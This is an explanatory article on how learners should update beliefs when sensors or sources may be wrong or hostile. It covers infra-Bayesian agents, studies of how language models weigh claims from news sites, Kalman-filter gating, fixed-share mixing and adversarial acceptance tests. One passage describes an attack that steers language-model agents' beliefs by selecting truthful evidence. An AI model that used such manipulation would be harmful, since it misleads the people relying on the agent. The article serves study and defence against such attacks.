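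Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. An opponent asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes". A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The opponent can predict both the true answers and the player's, and always picks a question the player will get wrong if there is one. The player therefore wins only when right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with the answers expects to gain 5 cents a round and accepts the bet, while an infra-Bayesian whose set includes such opponents declines.

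To update, the agent restricts each member of the set to the possibilities that fit the observation and adds the value of the excluded possibilities to a running total. This total keeps the agent's later choices consistent with the plan it would have made before the observation. The total doesn't restore the excluded possibilities, so the set has to contain members in which the sensor is wrong.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In their main test, one of two options gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the option with the higher chance of reward also had a chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent kept both kinds of world in its set without weighting them.

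| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent had no advantage over a Bayesian with an accurate prior, so its benefit is protection against a badly wrong one. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's.

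Worst-case reasoning can also stop an agent from learning. In another test, the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for one option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other, and could change at every step. The agent always took the second option, even if the first kept giving more reward, because an adversary could be making the first look attractive. Aryal and colleagues have so far applied the method only to small problems with a finite number of outcomes.

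### How language models weigh their sources

Many AI agents now run on language models, which receive reports as text from websites, users and other programs. These agents have no explicit sensor model, so researchers have to infer from the agents' answers how much weight each source gets.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in their professional reliability ratings.

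The models hardly distinguished between good and bad sources. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim, the models changed their answer more for the better site only 51% to 52% of the time. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Over all trials, the outcomes were:

| First answer | What the model did next | Share of trials |
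|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Abandoned it | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |

Newer and larger models were better at resisting false claims but no better at judging sources. GPT-5, the most recent model in the test, kept 92% of its correct answers, but the correlation between its changes and the reliability of the sources was only 0.03. A site's general reputation may be a poor guide to whether it is right about a trivia question, which could partly explain the low correlation.

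The models' ignorance about the sites was only part of the cause. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional ones. The models then followed their own ratings to some extent (a correlation of 0.46), and the correlation with actual reliability rose to 0.09. Telling the models to combine old and new evidence in a Bayesian way also made them more sensitive to sources, but they abandoned correct answers more often.

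*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared models with an explicit Bayesian calculation. Each model heard from a source how often an outcome occurs, then saw observations that contradicted the stated rate. A Bayesian learner would discount an unreliable source from the start and drop its figure once the evidence disagreed. The table gives the weight that three models placed on the stated rate, where 1 is full acceptance:

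| Model | Reliable source, at first | Unreliable source, at first | Reliable source, after 16 observations | Unreliable source, after 16 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source at first and dropped that source's figure much faster than the reliable source's. Gemma-3-27B initially accepted both sources completely.

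A model that judged every source correctly could still be misled if somebody chose which true statements it saw. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack that searches a pool of evidence for suitable items and builds a narrative around them. Checking each item for accuracy would not expose the attack, just as it would not expose the deletion of genuine records from a data set.

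Some developers instead give an agent a separate memory that stores beliefs as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested such a memory on artificial sequences of contradictory claims, without a language model. When the memory treated all claims as equally reliable, it scored 67.1 out of 100 for identifying the current truth, lower than the 73.5 for always accepting the latest claim. When it received the true reliability of each source, it scored 100, compared with 74.3 for accepting the latest claim and 48.2 for accepting the most frequent one. A deployed agent would have to estimate those reliabilities itself.

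## Detecting a bad sensor and restoring hypotheses already ruled out

A learner can often notice a fault before the fault changes its beliefs. Its hypotheses and sensor model predict how likely each report is, so it can compare each report with that prediction before updating. In the pipe example, the learner that fully trusted the sensor was certain of segment 7, so it assigned zero probability to a "yes" on the 1–4 question. This check would have caught the contradictory "yes" before the program divided zero by zero.

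### Comparing each report with its prediction

The learner predicts a yes-or-no report by multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it gives to "yes", then adding up the products. With the 10% error rate, and a weight of 0.729 on segment 7 after three answers, a "yes" to the 1–4 question has an 18% chance. Every answer has at least a 10% chance under this model, so no single answer can be very surprising, and the learner has to count contradictory answers instead. Once it has settled on a segment, about 10 of the next 100 answers should contradict that segment, give or take 3. If 25 do, either the segment is wrong or the sensor is worse than the model assumes.

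Such checks use the absolute probabilities that Bayes' rule ignores. After two or three instructions, a check would have alerted the AI agent whose reward formula had a sign error, even if the programmer had never thought of sign errors. The agent could then have stopped and asked for help, although the check would not have identified the error.

For a numerical sensor, the program measures surprise in standard deviations:

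z = (reading − predicted reading) ÷ √(variance of the learner's estimate + variance of the sensor's noise)

The sum under the root is the predictive variance. A gate is a rule that discards readings whose surprise exceeds some limit. If the model is correct and all errors are Gaussian, a gate that discards readings with z beyond ±3 rejects about 0.27% of good readings. When a reading has several components, the program combines their squared surprises, allowing for correlations, and compares the total with a chi-square distribution.

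Several surprising readings in a row are more informative than a single one. If the model is correct, two given consecutive readings will both fail this gate only about once in 137,000 tries. Averaging can also reveal a small, constant error that the gate usually misses. A sensor that reads one standard deviation too high passes the gate 98% of the time, but its average z over 25 readings will be near 1, when it should be within about 0.4 of zero. The program should also check for readings that fit too well, since a stuck sensor often repeats exactly the same number, without the usual noise.

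These tests can miss a fault that develops slowly. If a sensor drifts by a tiny amount at each step, the learner's estimate drifts with it, and so do its predictions. The learner then needs another source to detect the drift. If two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third may show which. This works only if they fail for different reasons, because three thermometers on the same faulty power supply can agree on a wrong temperature. On the pipe, an engineer could check the acoustic sensor against a pressure gauge, which noise from a nearby pump would not affect.

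### What a gate does to good readings

*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that the readings that pass a gate vary less than all the sensor's readings taken together. For readings with two components, the squared surprise should average 2, but behind a gate that passes 95% of good readings it averages 1.685. A program that estimates the sensor's noise from the accepted readings will therefore underestimate it, narrow the gate, and reject more good readings.

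Suppose a program measures a single known quantity, discards readings more than two standard deviations away, and repeatedly re-estimates the noise from the rest. Its estimate settles at about 53% of the true variance, and it rejects 15% of good readings instead of 5%. To correct this, the program can compare the accepted readings with the average expected after the cutoff, or gate, is applied. In Or's simulations of a moving target, the estimate settled at 80% of the true noise variance when the program ignored the gate and at 104% when it allowed for the gate.

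The same simulations show that a gate can increase position error when nothing is wrong. The typical error was 3.3 without a gate and 5.4 with a 95% gate and the correct noise setting. The 5.4 figure is an average, uncertain by about 1.1 in either direction, probably because the filter lost the target completely in a few of the 1,200 runs.

### Locked out after a real jump

A gate can also reject correct readings for a long time. Suppose a Kalman filter tracks a randomly drifting quantity with a process variance of 0.1 per step, using a sensor with a noise variance of 1. After many readings, the variance of the predicted reading settles at 1.37, so a three-standard-deviation gate accepts readings within 3.5 of the prediction. The quantity then jumps by 10 and stays there.

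The next reading is honest but 10 units from the prediction, so the gate rejects it. The filter's estimate stays where it was, and its variance grows by 0.1 with each step without an accepted reading. The gate widens to 10 units when the predictive variance reaches 11.1. By then, the filter has rejected 98 honest readings in a row. This count assumes every reading is exactly 10 units away. With ordinary noise, the filter would usually accept one after about 70.

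If a programmer instead scales the gate by the sensor's noise variance alone, the gate stays at 3 units however long the filter goes without accepting a reading. The filter then recovers only if the quantity happens to move back towards the old estimate.

| Treatment of surprising readings | Shift caused by one false reading 10 units away | Readings needed to get within 1 unit after a real jump of 10 |
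|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 2.7 | 8 |
| Gate scaled by predictive variance | 0 | 99 |
| Gate scaled by noise variance alone | 0 | Never |
| Inflate the noise variance | 0.4 | 11 |

The last row uses a rule from *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026). When z² exceeds the gate's limit, the filter keeps the reading but multiplies the assumed noise variance by z² divided by that limit. Here z² is 73 and the limit is 9, so the filter makes the variance about eight times larger. WoLF's weights work similarly. In this example, the rule removes most of the damage from a single outlier and delays recovery from a real jump by only three readings. The spacecraft system still uses a hard gate for the image features it tracks from frame to frame, and its designers chose that gate's limit by trial and error in simulations.

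### Telling an outlier from a change in the world

After one surprising reading, a sensor error and a real jump in the state look much the same. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, point out that filters built to resist sensor errors do worse than an ordinary Kalman filter after a jump, because they update even less. The posterior after such a reading should have two peaks, one near the old estimate and one near the reading, but many robust filters keep only one.

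The next reading often settles whether a surprising reading was an outlier or a real jump. Suppose each reading has a 1% chance of being an outlier, which could land anywhere in a range of 100 units, and each step has a 0.1% chance of a jump to anywhere in that range. A reading 10 units away is then ten times as likely to be an outlier as to come from a jump. If the next reading agrees with it, the outlier explanation requires a second outlier to have landed in the same place by chance, and the odds become about 270 to 1 in favour of a jump. The learner can make this calculation only if it kept both explanations after the first reading.

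Fisch and colleagues use a particle filter to keep competing explanations of the data. Each particle records a guess about which readings were outliers, which steps were jumps and how large they were, then runs its own Kalman filter based on that guess. The program uses the new reading to draw its guesses, because guesses drawn from the prior would rarely match a large anomaly. It also resamples past states, since a change in a trend may become visible only many readings later. A sensor stuck at a new value would still look like a jump, so the learner needs a cross-check to tell the two apart.

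Some learners keep a library of regimes, each with its own parameters, so that they can return to an old regime or create a new one. Such a learner can mistake an outlier for the start of a new regime. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* that adding WoLF does not solve this problem. WoLF limits how far an outlier can move the parameters of an existing regime, but the learner also has to decide which regime produced the reading. Because a new regime's parameters are still very uncertain, it gives an extreme reading a much higher probability than any established regime does. In the jump example, a new regime with a variance of 101 would make a reading 10 units away about 5 × 10^14 times as probable as the old regime did.

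Their solution is to choose a regime for a whole batch of readings at a time, again with WoLF's weights. One outlier then has little influence, because the other readings in the batch still fit the old regime. They tested this on 2,500 simulated observations from three regimes, with 1% of the observations replaced by extreme values:

| Method | Typical forecast error | Detected changes that were real | Real changes detected | Average delay, in readings |
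|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 101.7 | 55% | 36% | 0.2 |
| With WoLF only | 103.8 | 53% | 34% | 0.0 |
| With WoLF and batches | 46.1 | 96% | 99.6% | 3.4 |

The ordinary and WoLF-only versions each created more than 30 false regimes. A method with access to the whole series had a forecast error of only 2.9, so making decisions as the data arrive still makes forecasts less accurate. On hourly electricity demand, batching reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.47. On stock-market orders, where regimes can change quickly, tuning selected a batch size of one, which turns batching off.

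An engineer has to choose the batch size in advance, and larger batches delay detection of real changes. The method has to accept a real change that lasts for a whole batch, so it will also accept false readings that imitate such a change.

### Why standard repairs for zero probabilities do not last

Once a hypothesis has probability zero, the learner needs some way to make its probability positive again. Philosophers have looked for versions of Bayes' rule that still work when an event with probability zero happens. Earman (2020), in *Believing the Unbelievable*, examines the main proposals and concludes that none of them works under repeated updates.

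One proposal, regularity, is to start by giving every possibility a positive probability. Ordinary probabilities cannot do this for the points on a line, because only countably many possibilities can have positive probability. Some philosophers therefore allow infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than 1/N for every whole number N. Earman replies that regularity is still lost the first time an observation is treated as certain, because the update sets the probability of every excluded possibility to zero, even if it was infinitesimal.

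Popper functions take conditional probabilities as basic, so a learner can define its beliefs given an event F even if F has probability zero. After it learns F, however, its new beliefs no longer determine how to update on evidence incompatible with F. If it gets such evidence, it has to choose another Popper function, and the theory provides no rule for choosing one. Jeffrey's rule creates no new zero probabilities as long as no input is certain, but Earman objects that the learner would then have to keep its observations uncertain on purpose, for example by looking at things in dim candlelight.

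The candlelight objection is weak against a learner with fallible sensors, because its evidence about the world is already uncertain. The learner becomes certain only that the sensor's output was "no", which rules out no hypothesis about the leak if the sensor model never assigns an output zero probability. Earman's demand for a reason to prefer one set of new probabilities over another is harder to meet, and it applies to every practical method of restoring a hypothesis. His one successful example comes from quantum mechanics, where certainty about a suitable measurement result determines all the other probabilities, whatever the prior was.

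### Recomputing from a log

The least arbitrary choice is to return to the original prior and repeat the calculation without the bad report. Suppose an engineer learns, after three answers about the pipe, that someone was servicing the sensor during the first one. The engineer starts again from 1/8 per segment and uses only the other two answers, which leaves segments 3 and 7 at 0.5 each.

If the learner discovers the fault only when the repeated 1–4 question gives a different answer, it doesn't know which of the two answers is false. If it removes both, segments 3 and 7 are again at 0.5 each. It can instead keep all four answers and recompute with a better sensor model, such as one with the 10% error rate, which puts segments 3 and 7 at 0.405 each.

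To recompute the hypotheses' weights without a bad sensor's reports, the program has to store every raw report with its source and time. Recomputing takes longer as the log grows, but saving the weights after every thousand reports lets the program restart from the last copy made before the fault. Recomputing cannot restore a hypothesis that the original prior left out.

A learner that deletes reports because they contradict its favourite hypothesis will confirm that hypothesis, so the choice of which reports to delete should depend on evidence about the sensor and the period of the fault. An attacker can exploit recomputation by making a working sensor look broken, so that the learner deletes the sensor's genuine reports. A deletion audit can show whether the conclusion depends on the reports removed.

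### Mixing a little of the prior back in

A learner without a log can prevent any hypothesis from staying near zero. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced the standard method, fixed share, in *Tracking the Best Expert*. After each update, every hypothesis gives up a small share α of its weight, and the learner divides the total equally. In the version in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012), with N hypotheses, this is:

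new weight = (1 − α) × posterior weight + α/N

This is still Bayesian updating, but it assumes that the true hypothesis is redrawn with probability α between reports. As *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes, α = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and α = 1 discards everything learned so far.

With fixed share, even the learner that fully trusted the pipe sensor would have recovered. With eight segments and α = 0.008, each segment keeps a probability of at least 0.001 after every update, so the false "no" reduces segment 3 to 0.001 instead of zero. After the next two answers, segment 7 has probability 0.983, segment 3 has 0.007, segments 1 and 5 have 0.003 each, and the other four have 0.001 each. The truthful "yes" then reduces segments 5 to 8 to the minimum of 0.001, and segment 3 leads with 0.58, ahead of segment 1 with 0.25.

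If the model allows for more sensor error, a hypothesis can recover within a few reports. Suppose each honest report favours the true hypothesis by 9 to 1. A true hypothesis at probability 0.001 passes even odds after four reports, because 9⁴ is 6,561, and one at 10^(−9) does so after ten. Setting the minimum probability a million times lower therefore adds only six reports.

Restoring hypotheses worsens predictions on clean data only modestly if real changes are rare. Suppose a learner with eight hypotheses receives 10,000 reports, during which the truth changes once, and sets α to 1/10,000. Its total surprise, measured as the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the reports, is at most about 21 bits higher than that of a learner that knew in advance which hypothesis was true at each time. For 100,000 reports, with α reduced to match, the figure is 24. *Universal Codes from Switching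 Strategies* (2013) shows more generally that this gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of reports if the number of changes is fixed. Choosing the best α requires knowing roughly how often changes occur.

When the reports carry no information, mixing also makes the learner forget what it had learned. With α = 0.008, the probability of a hypothesis that the learner was certain of falls halfway to its uniform value after 86 such steps. A program can reduce this loss by raising only the weights that have fallen below a minimum, as in the projection update that *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes alongside fixed share.

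If the world tends to return to earlier states, the learner can mix in its own past posteriors instead of the prior. Bousquet and Warmuth introduced this method in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (2002). Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses and the learner sets aside a share of 0.001. An equal split gives each hypothesis about 10^(−6), and the right one then needs seven reports favoring it 9 to 1 to recover. If the share instead goes to a past posterior that gave the right hypothesis 0.9, that hypothesis restarts at 0.0009 and needs only four. Keeping every past posterior takes more memory and time with each report, but *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) studies a scheme in which the weight on older posteriors decays geometrically, so one running average per hypothesis can replace the full history.

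Both kinds of mixing also help an attacker. Four false reports in a row can now raise the probability of a false hypothesis from 0.001 to above 0.5, however much honest evidence the learner has received. An attack takes as many false reports as recovery takes honest ones, so an engineer should set the floor according to the longest run of false reports the learner has to withstand.

### Adding fresh particles

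A particle filter with no particles near the truth can recover if it replaces a few particles with new ones each round. In the pipe example, a filter with a million particles could replace 1,000 of them each round with particles spread evenly over the eight segments, which puts about 125 on segment 3. If honest reports then favour that segment, resampling multiplies those particles. This is the sampled form of fixed share, with α = 0.001.

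Random placement becomes inefficient when the hypotheses have several dimensions. Suppose a robot could be anywhere in a square hall 100 metres wide, facing any direction, and a useful particle has to be within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the truth. About one random particle in 57,000 qualifies, so adding 1,000 particles per round would produce a useful one about once every 57 rounds on average. The program can instead place new particles where they fit the latest reading. The robot then recovers much faster, but a false reading can send the new particles to the wrong place, and an attacker can use one to direct them to a chosen false position.

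### Choosing a new prior after a very unlikely event

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) proposes a rule for people who receive news they had considered almost impossible. The person assigns a probability to each of several priors but uses only the most probable one. If that prior gave the news a probability above a threshold ε, the person updates the prior by Bayes' rule. Otherwise the person uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the priors, switches to the prior that is now most probable, and updates that prior on the news. If ε is zero, the rule differs from ordinary Bayesian updating only when the prior in use gave the news probability zero, a case in which Bayes' rule is undefined.

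Ortoleva derives the rule from axioms. The main new one, dynamic coherence, rules out circular belief revision. If learning A would make a person certain of B, learning B would make them certain of C, and learning C would make them certain of A, then they must have the same preferences between bets whichever of the three they learn.

In the pipe example, the learner could give 90% probability to a prior under which the sensor never errs and 10% to one under which it errs 10% of the time. The four answers have probability zero under the first prior and 2.25% under the second, so the learner switches to the second and gives segments 3 and 7 a probability of 0.405 each. The rule requires the learner to believe the news completely, so the news has to be "the sensor answered no". If it were "the leak is not in 1–4", segment 3 would stay at zero under every prior.

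A Bayesian who averaged over both priors from the start would have reached the same result here. Ortoleva's rule is useful when there are too many sensor models to calculate at once, and he defends it as realistic for people who find it difficult to consider every model. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) also show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that some departures from Bayes' rule can do better than the rule when the model is wrong. But switching priors exposes the learner to bets that are sure to lose. Weinstein (2010) proves in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that these losses are small if switches are rare.

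Whether observations fall below the threshold depends on how the learner groups them. Five truthful answers to questions that each halve the list of hypotheses have a joint probability of 1/32, or about 3%, whatever the answers are. With a threshold of 5%, a learner that processed them together would abandon a good prior, while one that processed them one at a time would keep it. Calibrated tests such as z largely avoid this problem. An attacker can also trigger a switch with one extremely improbable report, and an attacker who knows how the learner ranks priors can choose a report that puts a bad prior first.

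### Acceptance tests

Before relying on a learner, an engineer can deliberately feed it false reports and measure the largest error they cause and how many uncorrupted reports the learner then needs to recover. The engineer should also measure how much less accurate the learner is than a simple learner when both receive the same uncorrupted reports.

The first tests use a single false report. For a yes-or-no sensor, the tester can try every possible answer against every hypothesis, which finds any zero in the likelihood. For a numerical sensor, the tester moves one reading from the normal range to the most extreme value the sensor can produce and records how far the estimate shifts. The tester should then run a separate test with a real jump of the same size in the measured quantity, because a filter that ignores every surprising reading would pass the outlier test.

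Repeated false reports reveal weaknesses that single ones do not. Suppose a learner has two equally likely hypotheses and receives 20 honest reports, each favouring the truth by 9 to 1. A run of false reports then favours the other hypothesis just as strongly. The table gives the number of honest reports needed afterwards to make the truth more probable than its rival, for ordinary Bayesian updating and for fixed share with a floor of 0.001:

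| False reports in a row | Ordinary updating | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 11 | 4 |
| 100 | 81 | 4 |

Ordinary updating resists short runs of bad readings better than fixed share does, but it takes far longer to recover from long runs. The right choice depends on whether the engineer expects brief attacks or long faults. On clean data, fixed share keeps the learner from becoming more than 99.9% sure.

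To test coordinated reports, the tester makes several sensors give the same false answer while keeping each within its normal range. If three of five sensors report falsely in every round and the other two report correctly, each round multiplies the odds in favor of the false hypothesis by 9. The learner with fixed share rates the false hypothesis as more probable after four rounds, and the ordinary learner does so after 21. A monitor should raise the alarm earlier, because three or more of five independent sensors would be wrong in fewer than 1% of rounds. The alarm has to stay on until somebody investigates, because the false reports stop being surprising once the learner assigns the false hypothesis a high probability.

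The tester should know how the learner works and time the false reports to do the most harm, for example just after a long period without informative reports. Thresholds and floors should be set before the test, using different data. Even if a learner recovers in all of 300 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than 1% of such cases.
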